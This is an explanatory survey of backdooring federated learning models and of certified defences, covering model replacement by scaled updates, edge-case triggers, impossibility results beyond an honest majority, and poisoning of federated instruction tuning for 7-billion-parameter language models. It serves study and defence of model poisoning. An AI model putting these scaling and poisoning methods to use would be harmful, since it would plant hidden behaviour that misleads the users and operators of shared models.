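# Can backdoors be certifiably removed from federated models without assumptions on the attacker fraction?

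## What is a backdoor in a federated model, and what would certify its removal?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners. The usual example is a phone keyboard that suggests the next word. The best training data is what people type, but they would rather not upload it. So each phone, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own text and sends only the resulting change to a central server, which combines the changes from many clients into one global model. Hospitals can train a shared model on patient records in the same way.

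The server never sees the data and cannot check how a client trained, so a malicious client can send any update. That update may plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a pattern or feature the attacker has chosen, called the trigger. The model works normally on all other inputs. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) made an image classifier label cars with racing stripes as birds and a word predictor finish certain sentences with a word the attacker chose.

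Nobody has settled whether a defence can always prevent backdoors or remove them afterwards. The question goes back to *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020), which introduced edge-case backdoors. These act on natural inputs so rare that few or no honest clients hold examples of them. The strongest versions of the attack got past every defence tested, but the paper left open whether any defence could work. The attackers were a small minority, as few as 0.5 to 1% of clients. A harder problem is to prove, rather than show by testing, that a defence works however many clients are malicious.

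### One round of federated averaging

The standard training method comes from *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016). The model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are $w_t$ at the start of round $t$. A round goes as follows.

1. The server picks a random set $S$ of clients and sends them $w_t$.
2. Each client $k$ in $S$ trains the model on its own $n_k$ examples, usually for a few passes, and arrives at its own weights $w^k_{t+1}$.
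3. The clients send their results back, and the server averages them, giving more say to clients with more data:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S} \frac{n_k}{n_S}\,(w^k_{t+1} - w_t), \qquad n_S = \sum_{k \in S} n_k .$$

The difference in brackets is client $k$'s update. The server's formula for combining updates is called its aggregation rule, and this one is federated averaging.

Honest clients differ a great deal because one person's photos or messages are a poor sample of everyone's, so an unusual update is weak evidence of malice. Training can also continue after the model is deployed, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out, which gives a malicious client more chances to be selected.

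### What a malicious client can change

In data poisoning, the weaker kind of attack, the attacker tampers with the training examples on a device, for instance by adding striped cars labelled "bird", and the device then trains as the protocol prescribes. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the device and chooses its update directly. Bagdasaryan and colleagues assume an attacker who can alter the data, the training procedure and the finished weights, and can change tactics from round to round, but cannot control the aggregation rule or honest clients.

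The difference is large because averaging dilutes each client's change. Suppose ten clients with equal amounts of data take part in a round, and the model has a single weight, now at 2.0, which the attacker wants to move to 5.0. Training is nearly finished, so the nine honest clients send small changes that add up to 0.2. If the attacker sends the change it wants, +3, the new weight is 2.0 + (3 + 0.2)/10 = 2.32, and most of the attack is lost. If it sends ten times as much, +30, the new weight is 2.0 + (30 + 0.2)/10 = 5.02, and the global model is nearly identical to the attacker's. This is called model replacement, and the same arithmetic applies to each weight in a model with millions of them. It works best when the model is close to its final state, and the attacker needs to know roughly how much weight the server gives each client.

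Overstating $n_k$ has a similar effect. If nine clients hold 500 examples each and the tenth claims 4,500, the tenth gets half the total weight. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for federated backdoor attacks and defences, gives all clients equal weight for this reason, though equal weights do not protect against a scaled update.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, had already proved the general point in one line. Let the server combine the clients' vectors $V_1,\dots,V_n$ as $F = \sum_i \lambda_i V_i$, with no $\lambda_i$ equal to zero, and let $U$ be any result the attacker would like. A malicious client $n$ that knows the other vectors sends

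$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U - \sum_{i<n} \lambda_i V_i\Big),$$

the honest terms cancel, and $F = U$. One malicious client among a million is enough. Plain averaging therefore comes with no guarantee at any attacker fraction above zero (the attacker fraction being the share of all clients that the attacker controls). A guarantee has to come from another aggregation rule, from limits on the updates the server accepts, or from something done to the model afterwards.

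In experiments, the gap between the two kinds of poisoning is as wide as the arithmetic suggests. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues let a single malicious client take part in a single round, the global model immediately reached almost 100% accuracy on the backdoor task, with no loss on the main task. The backdoor then faded gradually. Data poisoning under the same conditions did not introduce a backdoor. In word prediction with about 80,000 clients, 8 malicious ones were enough for 50% accuracy on the backdoor task. Data poisoning needed at least fifty times as many, though the paper is inconsistent about the exact number. Its introduction gives 400, while its results section gives 2.5% of clients, which would be about 2,000.

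### Measuring a backdoor

The standard measure of a backdoor is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's output. An attacker wants this rate to be high but also wants the model to stay accurate on ordinary inputs, because people won't deploy a model that visibly fails on them.

A zero attack success rate is the wrong test for a clean model, because clean models also make mistakes. In one of the 2018 experiments, data poisoning with a pixel pattern failed completely, but the measured rate was still 10% because a tenth of the test images were birds, the attacker's target class. Optimised triggers are a bigger problem for this test. Instead of using a fixed sticker or pattern, the attacker computes one that already pushes the current model towards the wanted answer. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, Dao and colleagues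 found that such a trigger succeeded up to 60% of the time before the attacker had poisoned anything.

So "removal" can only mean reducing the backdoor's success rate to the level expected in a model trained without any malicious client, and that level depends on the trigger. Much of the literature uses a cruder test. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a 50% success rate as the line between a failed defence and a successful one, so a defence can pass even if the backdoor works one time in three.

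### What secure aggregation hides

Many systems are designed so that the server cannot check individual updates for scaling, because an update can leak what a person typed. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes a protocol that gives the server only the total. Suppose client A's value is 5 and client B's is 7. They privately agree on a random number, 3, as a mask. A adds it and sends 8, B subtracts it and sends 4, and the server gets the correct sum, 12, without seeing either client's value. In the real protocol, every pair of clients shares such a mask, sums wrap around at a fixed number so that each masked value looks completely random, and extra steps recover the total if a phone drops out partway through.

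The threat models in that paper have every client following the protocol honestly. Secure aggregation protects clients from a curious server, but it does not protect the model from a malicious client, whose update is masked and added to the total like any other. The overhead of masking also grows with the square of the number of clients, so the Google system described in *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019) runs the protocol on separate groups of up to hundreds of devices. The server can therefore compare group totals at most.

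This rules out many defences in practice. *CQSA* (2026), which tries to reconcile the two goals, notes that hiding individual updates limits the server's ability to detect misbehaving clients. The tests in BackFed assume the server can see every update, so a defence that scores well there may not do as well in a system that uses secure aggregation. Limits on update size can still be enforced, because a client can prove cryptographically that its update is below the limit without revealing it. Fenaux and colleagues mention this as an advantage of size limits, but they also broke that defence with one malicious client out of 20, reaching a 90% attack success rate. Defences that work only on the finished global model avoid the conflict.

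### Preventing, detecting and removing

Papers in this field use "defence" to mean prevention, detection or removal. Prevention means keeping the backdoor out of the global model during training, by filtering updates or using an aggregation rule that is less sensitive to outliers. Detection means identifying malicious clients or determining whether a finished model contains a backdoor. Removal means changing a model that may already be compromised until the trigger stops working, for instance by training it further on clean examples. Some methods combine these. *FedSurrogate* (2026) flags suspicious clients and replaces the layers where the attack concentrates with the same layers from the most similar trusted client, rather than dropping the flagged clients.

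A defence can detect most malicious updates and still fail to keep the backdoor out. In BackFed the best detector was Multi-Krum, which keeps the updates that lie closest to one another. In this test it was given the number of malicious updates to expect. Against one optimised trigger it caught 81.8% of the malicious updates, but the attack success rate was still 100%. The updates it missed were presumably enough, because the trigger already partly worked on the clean model.

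Honest training also does not reliably remove a backdoor after the attack stops. Dao and colleagues continued training with plain averaging for 300 rounds after the last poisoned update. On a set of handwritten characters, a backdoor with a fixed pattern dropped below 50% success after 48 rounds, but one with an optimised trigger was still above 50% after 299.

A proof that backdoors are prevented concerns the training process, so it has to account for who took part. A proof that they are removed could in principle start from an arbitrary model, without any facts about the clients, and would then hold at every attacker fraction. It would need some other source of information about what a clean model looks like, and much of the difficulty is whether one is available.

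### A defence that has survived and a defence with a proof

Defences that worked in tests have later been broken, which is a reason to want certificates. After the first model-replacement attacks, a 2019 paper by Ziteng Sun and others found that limiting the size of updates and adding a little noise largely stopped them. A year later, Wang and colleagues got past those measures and several more elaborate aggregation rules by choosing rarer inputs and keeping their updates within the permitted size. Fenaux and colleagues then built an attacker that knows the aggregation rule, its settings and every honest update before it sends its own. It broke all seven defences they tested, three of them with a single malicious client out of 20.

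The same paper offers combinations of defences, and three of these withstood that attacker with up to 8 malicious clients out of 20. On CIFAR-10 the attack success rate stayed between about 14 and 36%. The paper accurately calls these three "undefeated", but the term covers only the attacks the researchers ran. They conjecture that a well-chosen pair of defences leaves an attacker no gap, and they support this with experiments rather than a proof.

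A certificate is a proof that no attack within stated limits can change the result, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. *FLCert* (2022) takes a vote among several global models and proves that, for a given test input, up to a certain number of malicious clients cannot change the winning label. That number, called the certified radius, varies from input to input and grows with the winning label's lead in the vote. If the radius for one image is five clients, the certificate gives no assurance against six, or about any other image.

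### Two meanings of "without assumptions on the attacker fraction"

Some defences make no assumption about the attacker fraction in the sense that they do not need it as an input. The server in *FLTrust* (2020) works without the number of malicious clients and relies on its own small clean dataset of perhaps 100 examples. The filtering method in *On the Out-of-Distribution Backdoor Attack for Federated Learning* (2025) also does not require the server to have that number in advance.

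This is worth having, because guessing the number is costly in both directions. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, studied attackers who want to ruin a model in general, not to plant backdoors in it, but backdoor defences often use the same aggregation rules. Let $f$ be the true number of malicious clients out of $n$, and $\hat f$ the number the rule is set to tolerate. If $\hat f$ is too low, the result can be arbitrarily bad. A trimmed mean, for example, throws away the $\hat f$ largest and $\hat f$ smallest values of each weight before averaging, and any further extreme values stay in. If $\hat f$ is too high, the server pays for the caution, since the error it cannot avoid grows in proportion to

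$$\frac{\hat f}{n - f - \hat f}.$$

With 20 clients of which 2 are malicious, a correct guess gives 2/16, or 0.125. Guessing 8 to be safe gives 8/10, more than six times as large.

But a rule can depend on the attacker fraction even if running it doesn't require an estimate of that fraction. The coordinate-wise median, which takes the middle value of each weight across all clients, requires no such estimate. But if 11 of 20 clients are malicious and send the same extreme value, that value becomes the median and the rule gives no protection. Chen and colleagues assume $f < n/2$ throughout, citing an earlier proof that the problem is otherwise intractable. The assumption is also common in recent work on backdoors. *SCRUB-FL*, a removal method published in June 2026, requires that fewer than half of the clients be malicious and describes this assumption as standard.

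The open question is about the stronger meaning, a guarantee that holds at every attacker fraction. Such a guarantee can still depend on other assumptions. *ByGARS* (2020) aimed to handle any number of attackers, and its tests included a run with one honest participant and seven malicious ones. Its server scores each participant against a small dataset held on the server, so the method relies on an assumption about that data instead of one about the participants, which may well be easier to satisfy. However, *ByGARS* addressed attacks meant to disrupt training, and a model that trains well can still carry a backdoor.

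### Why the model has to stay useful

Without a further condition, the question has a trivial answer, because setting all the weights to random numbers removes every backdoor but makes the model useless. Fenaux and colleagues explicitly dismiss this case. They also rule out a server with enough clean data to discard the federated model and train a new one alone. This would give a perfect guarantee against malicious clients, since no client contributed, but it would also make the clients unnecessary. They therefore allow the server only 1 to 4% of the total data. In their main experiments that is 2,000 images, fewer than the average client holds. Dao and colleagues allow the server no clean data, on the grounds that having it contradicts the privacy that federated learning is meant to protect.

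Between the trivial answers, models vary in usefulness. The three surviving combinations in *Hammer and Anvil* reached between 75 and 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 83 to 85% for the undefended model under attack. Whether that loss of accuracy is acceptable depends on the application, so a certificate of removal should state it.

Under these conditions, the question is whether a procedure can take a model that $n$ clients trained together, and that is accurate on ordinary inputs, and return one of nearly the same accuracy, with a proof that no trigger's success rate on it exceeds the rate on a model trained without malicious clients by more than a stated margin. The server has too little clean data to train such a model alone. The proof must hold for any number of malicious clients from zero to $n$.

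The upper end of that range is hard because, if all $n$ clients are malicious, there are no honest updates, and no vote or comparison among clients can help the server. It must then distinguish a clean model from a compromised one using only the model itself or the little data it can trust.

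## Why does a guarantee depend on the share of malicious clients?

A server that has only the information its clients send cannot guarantee a model free of backdoors once half of those clients are malicious. This is true for any aggregation rule and any amount of computing power. For rare inputs, the limit is far below half.

### Two worlds with identical updates

Suppose 1,000 clients train a model to read road signs, and one sign is new to the server. Half of the clients have photos of it labelled "stop", and the other half have the same photos labelled "yield". All the clients follow the training protocol exactly.

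1. In world A the sign means "stop". The first 500 clients are honest, and the other 500 are malicious and have changed their labels.
2. In world B the sign means "yield". The second 500 are honest, and the first 500 have changed their labels.
3. A client's update depends on its data and on the model it received. Both are the same in the two worlds, so the server receives the same 1,000 updates in the first round and computes the same new model. The same holds in every later round.
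4. The server therefore ends up with the same final model in both worlds, and whatever that model answers for the sign is wrong in one of them.

Randomizing the rule doesn't help, because if it produces a "stop" model with probability $q$, it fails with probability $1-q$ in world A and $q$ in world B, and one of these is at least one half. The same argument applies when most clients are malicious. With 700 malicious clients and 300 honest ones, 300 of the attackers can mirror the honest clients while the other 400 send the same thing in both worlds.

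With 499 attackers, the server can determine which of the two worlds it is in, but only if it can assume that fewer than half of its clients are malicious. Many proofs start from this assumption because it rules out one of the worlds. Information from outside the clients can also rule one out. For example, the server could have a trusted dataset that includes the sign, or prior knowledge that a sticker on a stop sign doesn't change its meaning. The argument holds only when the server can't rule out either world.

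Each client has a loss function, which measures how badly a model fits its data, and the server wants the model with the lowest total loss for the honest clients. *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (Liu, Gupta and Vaidya, 2021) proves that if at least half the clients are malicious, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee a result within any fixed distance of that model.

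### Only clients with relevant data count

Suppose the sign is rare, and only 3 honest clients among the 1,000 have photographed it. Three attackers, or 0.3% of clients, can then create the tie by holding the same photos with the wrong label. The other 994 clients send the same updates in both worlds, so they can't break the tie. If no honest client has a photo of the sign, no honest updates oppose even a single attacker.

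This version assumes that the 994 provide no information about the sign, which is rarely quite true. A model trained on thousands of images of aeroplanes will usually recognise one in an unfamiliar livery. But real data also contain exceptions, such as whales that look like fish, and a server can't distinguish an honest client with a true exception from an attacker with an invented one.

Liu and colleagues work with an exact condition that captures this, called 2f-redundancy. Take any group $S$ of $n-f$ clients and any smaller group $\hat S$ inside it with at least $n-2f$ members. The condition requires

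$$\arg\min_\theta \sum_{i\in \hat S} Q_i(\theta) \;=\; \arg\min_\theta \sum_{i\in S} Q_i(\theta),$$

so that leaving out up to $f$ more clients never changes which models fit best. The server has to be ready to discount any $f$ clients, and those might all be honest, which leaves $n-2f$ honest clients to rely on. Recovering the honest clients' best model exactly is possible if and only if this condition holds. In the road-sign example $f$ is 3. Leaving out the three honest photographers changes the set of best models, because models that misread the sign now fit the remaining data just as well, and so the condition fails.

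Researchers disagree about how often the condition holds in practice. *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Federated Local SGD under 2f-Redundancy* (2021) describes it as arising naturally in many applications, and it holds trivially when all clients draw their data from one distribution. Liu and colleagues imply that clients rarely do. They propose a weaker condition, that leaving out the extra clients moves the best model by a distance of at most $\epsilon$. An algorithm can then get within $2\epsilon$ of the right model, but if the weaker condition fails, no algorithm can guarantee getting within $\epsilon$. This bound protects against backdoors less than it may seem to, since a small change in the weights can be enough to change the answer on a few rare inputs.

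### Breakdown points when clients' data differ

The share of malicious clients at which every guarantee fails is called the breakdown point. With similar data across clients it is one half. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, proved that it is lower when honest clients differ, and by how much. Their measure of difference uses gradients. The gradient $\nabla \mathcal{L}_i(\theta)$ gives the direction and size of the change that client $i$'s data call for, and $\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}(\theta)$ is the average over the set $\mathcal{H}$ of honest clients. They assume that, for every $\theta$,

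$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{H}} \big\|\nabla \mathcal{L}_i(\theta)-\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}(\theta)\big\|^2 \;\le\; G^2 + B^2\,\big\|\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}(\theta)\big\|^2 .$$

$G$ allows a fixed amount of disagreement, and $B$ lets the disagreement grow when the average gradient is large. Earlier theory used $G$ alone, which fails even for ordinary least-squares regression. With both terms, a guarantee is possible only if

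$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2+B^2}.$$

The breakdown point is the familiar half when $B$ is 0, a third when $B$ is 1, and a quarter when $B^2$ is 2.

The proof is a two-worlds argument with a third group added. The first $f$ clients have losses that are lowest when the model is at a point $z$, and the last $f$ have losses that are lowest at 0. The $n-2f$ clients in the middle also have their lowest losses at 0, but these rise only slowly as the model moves away. In one scenario the last $f$ clients are malicious, and in the other the first $f$ are. The middle group is honest in both, like the 994 clients who had never seen the sign. A larger $B$ allows the middle group's losses to rise more slowly. Past the breakdown point, they can rise so slowly that $z$ can be arbitrarily far from 0, and every model is then badly wrong in at least one scenario.

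Attackers also do damage below the breakdown point. For a standard class of well-behaved loss functions, Allouah and colleagues show that the error no algorithm can avoid grows in proportion to

$$\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\,G^2 .$$

With 20 clients, 4 of them malicious, the fraction is 4/12, or about 0.33, when $B$ is 0. It rises to 4/4, or 1, when $B^2$ is 2, and a fifth malicious client would then make the denominator zero.

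Another experiment used handwritten digits, with each client holding examples of a single digit. There were 10 honest clients and between 1 and 9 malicious ones, who reversed the sign of their updates. Four aggregation rules, including Krum, the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean, failed once the malicious share passed about a quarter, even with an extra step that mixes each update with its nearest neighbours. The theorem is consistent with such an early failure, but it can't be used to predict the exact threshold because $B$ is hard to measure for a real dataset.

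These results limit what a defence can do, and even below the breakdown point a model can still contain a backdoor, because the guarantee only bounds the average loss over honest clients' data. If the attacker's chosen inputs make up one in ten thousand of those examples, a model that gets all of them wrong loses only 0.01 percentage points of accuracy, which any realistic error bound would permit.

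### How many poisoned examples are too many?

The same reasoning works when one counts examples instead of clients, and learning theorists had worked it out long before federated learning existed. In Leslie Valiant's malicious-noise model of 1985, an attacker replaces each training example with probability $\eta$. Suppose an input makes up a share $p$ of the clean data. Correct examples of it then arrive at rate $(1-\eta)p$, and if the attacker spends everything on the same input with a wrong label, wrong ones arrive at rate $\eta$. The two rates are equal when

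$$p = \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}.$$

An attacker who controls 1% of the examples can match the number of honest examples for any input that makes up about 1% of the data, and can outnumber them for any rarer input.

At the tie, a model that gives a fixed answer has error $p$ in one of the two worlds, while a model that guesses at random has error $p/2$ in both. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026) confirms both numbers. It shows that the best achievable error for models with fixed answers is about $\eta/(1-\eta)$ and that no learner can do better than half of that, and it gives an algorithm that comes arbitrarily close to the half. Solving these bounds for the noise rate gives the textbook thresholds. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) derives that no learner can reach error $\varepsilon$ at a noise rate of $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ or more, while *The Probably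 Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) gives $2\varepsilon/(1+2\varepsilon)$, which follows from the bound for random guessing. In both cases the tolerable noise rate is roughly as small as the target error. More data doesn't help, because the number of poisoned examples grows in proportion.

These bounds concern the worst possible data. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) considers a particular task and input. Let $n$ now be the number of clean examples that the most efficient learner needs to get that input right, and $N$ the size of the training set. The paper conjectures that no defence can tolerate more than $N/n$ poisoned examples, up to a constant factor. With $N = 50{,}000$ and $n = 500$, this limit, the lethal dose, is on the order of 100. If relevant examples are so rare that a learner must see half the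 data to find one, $n$ is 25,000 and the lethal dose is around 2.

The conjecture rests on the idea that if $N/n$ of the $N$ examples in a training set are poisoned, about one in every $n$ is bad, so even a sample just large enough to learn from is probably contaminated. Two theorems in the paper make this more precise. Let $U$ and $V$ be two possible data distributions that call for different answers, and let $\delta$ be the total variation distance between them, meaning the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. A learner needs at least about $1/\delta$ clean examples to tell them apart. An attacker who changes $\delta N$ examples on average can make data from $U$ indistinguishable from data from $V$. This adds to the two-worlds argument a count of the changes the attacker needs, and that count is smaller for inputs that take more clean examples to learn.

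The conjecture remains unproved in general, but Wang, Levine and Feizi prove it for several simple tasks. The task closest to edge-case backdoors has $m$ equally common inputs with unrelated labels, so a learner can only memorise them. The learner needs on the order of $m$ clean examples, and poisoning about one part in $m$ of the training set defeats any defence. The proof covers only learners for which swapping an input's labels in the training data also swaps their answers for that input. Like the road-sign example, this condition excludes outside knowledge.

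The conjecture assumes a strong attacker who knows the clean distribution and can both add and delete examples. It also implies that better learners make better defences. Wang, Levine and Feizi used stronger data augmentation, which creates extra training images by altering existing ones, to double the certified robustness of a voting defence on CIFAR-10 and triple it on a traffic-sign dataset, with no loss of accuracy.

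In federated learning, the dose corresponds to only a few clients. If 200 clients split 50,000 images, each holds 250 on average, so a single client can exceed a dose of 100 images.

### The edge-case experiments of 2020

*Attack of the Tails* put this into practice before most of the theory above existed. Wang and colleagues simulated five federated systems and, for each, chose natural inputs that were absent from the standard dataset.

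| Task | Clients in total | Clients per round | Rare inputs | Attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification (CIFAR-10) | 200 | 10 | Southwest Airlines planes | "truck" |
| Digit recognition (EMNIST) | 3,383 | 30 | Sevens from old Swedish church records | "1" |
| Image classification (ImageNet) | 1,000 | 10 | People in certain ethnic dress | An unrelated label |
| Sentiment of tweets (Sentiment140) | 1,948 | 10 | Praise for the director Yorgos Lanthimos | "negative" |
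| Next-word prediction (Reddit) | 80,000 | 100 | Sentences about Athens | A word with a negative meaning |

They report that 1% of clients or fewer were enough to plant a backdoor across these tasks. When attackers took part less often, the backdoor took longer to establish but still succeeded if training ran long enough. Model poisoning got past all five defences. Data poisoning was less successful, and Krum and Multi-Krum stopped it on the image task.

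One experiment, by Wang and colleagues, comes close to testing whether relevant data matter. They varied the attacker's share of the rare inputs (100%, 50% or 10%) by giving correctly labelled examples to some honest clients. On all five tasks the attack weakened as the honest share grew. It was still fairly strong at 50%, where the two sides should tie according to the simple argument. They think honest training on these examples erases the backdoor. This fits the theory, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of examples from the effect of the number of clients who hold them.

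The same experiments showed that filtering can also exclude honest clients with unusual data. Wang and colleagues divided the images of Southwest planes between the attacker and ten honest clients. Krum, which selects the single update closest to its neighbours, never selected an update from any of the eleven. Multi-Krum sometimes did, but only when several of the ten honest clients took part in the same round. Neither rule distinguished these honest clients from the attacker.

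In a second test, 90 clients held similar shares of CIFAR-10, and one honest client also had 588 correctly labelled photos of planes from another airline, WOW. Krum kept the backdoor out but also rejected this client, and the final model recognised WOW planes poorly. Wang and colleagues measured fairness as the lowest accuracy on any client's data divided by the highest, and it was worse with Krum than with no defence. Similarly, adding noise to the model reduced accuracy on Southwest planes more than overall accuracy.

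Later filters wrongly flag fewer honest clients, but they still flag some. *FedSurrogate* wrongly flags fewer than 10% of honest clients in its own tests, against 31 to 32% for the nearest defence of comparable strength. A filter that relies on updates alone can't avoid flagging some clients with truly rare data, because if it accepted them all, it would also accept an attacker who imitates them.

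### Small attacker fractions and the multi-party theorem

Below the breakdown point one might hope for complete protection. Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed (2019), in *Universal Multi-Party Poisoning Attacks*, show that in general this is impossible. Their theorem applies to any learning protocol with $m$ parties, including federated learning and any defence built into it. Choose a bad outcome, for instance that the final model misreads one particular image, and let $\mu$ be the probability that this happens with no attacker, through bad luck in the data. An attacker who controls $k$ of the parties can raise the probability to about

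$$\mu^{\,1-p\,k/m},$$

where $p$, between 0 and 1, limits how far a corrupted party's messages may depart from honest ones. At $p=1$ the attacker controls them completely.

The theorem comes from work on coin flipping in cryptography, where several parties who don't trust one another try to produce a fair random bit. In any such protocol with $m$ parties, some group of $k$ parties can raise the probability of a chosen outcome from $\mu$ to at least $\mu^{1-k/m}$. Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed (2018), in *Multi-party Poisoning through Generalized p-Tampering*, trace this bound to a 1989 result by Michael Ben-Or and Nathan Linial.

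An example shows where the exponent comes from. Suppose ten parties each draw a number, and the protocol fails only if all ten draws are bad. If each draw is bad with probability 0.741, the protocol fails with probability $0.741^{10}$, or 5%. An attacker who controls one party makes that draw bad for certain. The other nine must still be bad by chance, so the probability of failure rises to $0.741^9 = 0.05^{0.9}$, or about 6.7%. If the attacker controls five parties, it is $0.05^{0.5}$, or about 22%. No attacker can do better against this protocol, so nobody can improve the general bound.

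In a real learning protocol, the attacker sends messages that an honest party might have sent, but favours those that make failure more likely. The labels are all correct. Secure aggregation does not prevent the attack described by Mahloujifar and colleagues, because it requires only the effect of past updates on the shared model. They assume that the attacker can draw fresh samples from every party's data distribution, which is generous to the attacker. They defend this assumption by analogy with cryptography, where security is defined against an attacker who has everything that might leak.

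The theorem applies to certified removal because a clean-up step after training is also part of the protocol. If clean training misclassifies an image 5% of the time, no defence can guarantee an error rate below 22% against every attacker who controls half the clients, or below 6.7% against every attacker who controls a tenth. So a certificate has to allow a margin that grows with the attacker fraction.

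This is much weaker than the two-worlds result. The attack can only amplify an existing chance of failure, so if $\mu$ is zero it stays zero. If $\mu$ is one in a million, controlling half the parties raises it only to one in a thousand, and controlling 1% raises it to about 1.15 in a million. A defender could reasonably accept that. The theorem also doesn't show that an attacker can plant a backdoor of its choice that works reliably. For small attacker fractions, the rare-input argument is the more serious problem.

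### The honest majority in 2026

Recent defences still state a limit on the share of malicious clients. *FedSurrogate*, published in May 2026, requires fewer than half of the clients to be malicious because it groups similar updates and trusts the largest group, which must contain more than half of the clients. If the malicious clients formed that group, the layer replacement step would copy their layers into the honest clients' updates.

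*SCRUB-FL* works on the finished model but depends on information that clients gather during training. It was tested with up to 40% malicious clients. It assumes that malicious clients poison their data but otherwise follow the protocol, including a step in which each client trains a small generative model on examples it finds suspicious. The server later uses these models to reconstruct the trigger. The guarantee would not cover an attacker who skipped or falsified that step, whatever the share of malicious clients.

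*Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) tested backdoors with poisoned data held by less than half of the clients and by more than half. Instruction tuning trains a language model on example requests and answers. The experiments used Vicuna and Llama 2, each with about 7 billion parameters, and ran for 100 rounds with ten clients. Some clients unknowingly held poisoned examples, as they might after downloading a public dataset, but none was malicious. With 10% of the training data poisoned and no defence, the attack success rate was between 93 and 99.5%, whether the trigger was a common word such as "Firstly" or a meaningless string.

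The paper's next experiment varied the share of clients with poisoned data and tested three defences. Below one half, Krum and a filter called FreqFed kept the attack success rate close to zero while lowering accuracy by 1 to 2%. Above one half, both failed. The third defence, FoundationFL, adds synthetic updates before aggregating. Its attack success rate rose with the share of affected clients, much as it did with no defence. The abstract's description of existing defences as "fundamentally ineffective" against this threat is too strong, because Krum and FreqFed worked well when fewer than half the clients were affected. The experiment used only ten clients, so it can't locate the threshold precisely.

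The filters in this study failed even though the updates came from clients who followed the protocol in good faith. Clients' intentions make no difference to the two-worlds argument, because clients with wrong labels send the same updates whether or not they know the labels are wrong. The honest majority that the proofs need is therefore a majority of clients with clean data. Vetting participants can't ensure this if a popular dataset puts the same poisoned examples on most of their devices.

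## What do existing certificates prove?

Researchers have proved several certificates for federated learning, each of which limits the attack in some way. Voting methods allow malicious clients to behave arbitrarily but limit how many there can be. Other methods allow any number of malicious clients but limit the size of the trigger or how the clients attack. Recovery methods assume that the server already knows which clients are malicious.

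### Voting among separately trained models

A malicious client can corrupt only the models it helps to train. *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021) uses this fact to derive a certificate for a method that trains many models on different groups of clients and combines their predictions by vote. The follow-up, *FLCert*, includes a simpler version in which the groups don't overlap.

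1. The server assigns each of the $n$ clients to one of $N$ groups by hashing its user ID, which means turning the ID into a group number by a fixed scrambling rule. Clients can't change their IDs after registration, so they can't switch groups.
2. Each group trains its own model with any ordinary federated method. The server fixes the random seed, so the same honest clients always produce the same model.
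3. To classify an input, the server runs all $N$ models and returns the most common label. In a tie, the label that comes first in the list wins.

Suppose that with only honest clients an input gets $n_y$ votes for the winning label $y$ and $n_z$ for the runner-up $z$. Now let $m$ clients turn malicious. They belong to at most $m$ groups, and every other group trains the same model and votes as before. At worst, each affected group switches from $y$ to $z$, so the new counts satisfy

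$$n'_y \ge n_y - m, \qquad n'_z \le n_z + m .$$

The winner can't change while $n_y - m$ is larger than $n_z + m$. Solving for $m$ and allowing for ties gives the certified radius

$$m^* = \left\lfloor \frac{n_y - n_z - t}{2} \right\rfloor,$$

where $t$ is 1 if $z$ would win a tie and 0 if $y$ would.

Suppose 1,000 clients are split into 100 groups of ten, each group trains one model, and the models vote on how to classify a stop sign with a sticker on it. If 80 models vote "stop", 15 vote "yield" and 5 vote for something else, the radius is 32. With 32 malicious clients, "stop" still wins 48 to 47 in the worst case, but with 33 it could lose 47 to 48. The prediction therefore stays the same with any 32 malicious clients, or 3.2% of the total, whatever they send and whichever groups they are in.

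The bound also works in reverse, and a server would have to use it that way because it sees the votes only after any attack has happened. If the server observes a vote of 80 to 15 and at most 32 clients are malicious, undoing their influence can't change the winner, so the label is the one that an all-honest set of clients would have produced.

The server doesn't need to know the trigger, because the certificate applies to the input with the trigger already in it. Models trained without a malicious client never learned the trigger, so they classify the input as they would without it. In tests, *FLCert* had similar certified accuracy on triggered and ordinary inputs. But if a trigger were optimised to fool clean models, the certificate would protect whatever label the fooled models chose.

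The original method of Cao and colleagues uses overlapping groups, each a random set of $k$ clients. If $m$ clients are malicious, the share of all possible groups that contain at least one of them is $1 - \binom{n-m}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. Let $p_y$ and $p_z$ be the shares of possible groups that vote for the top two labels. The winner survives if

$$p_y - p_z > 2 - 2\,\frac{\binom{n-m}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} .$$

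With 100 clients and groups of ten, there are about $1.73 \times 10^{13}$ possible groups, so the server trains models for only a few hundred of them and estimates the shares with a confidence interval. It abstains when the result is too close to decide. Because the shares are estimated, the certificate is probabilistic, whereas a certificate from disjoint groups is deterministic. In the *FLCert* experiments, the chance that any radius in the test set was wrong was at most one in a thousand.

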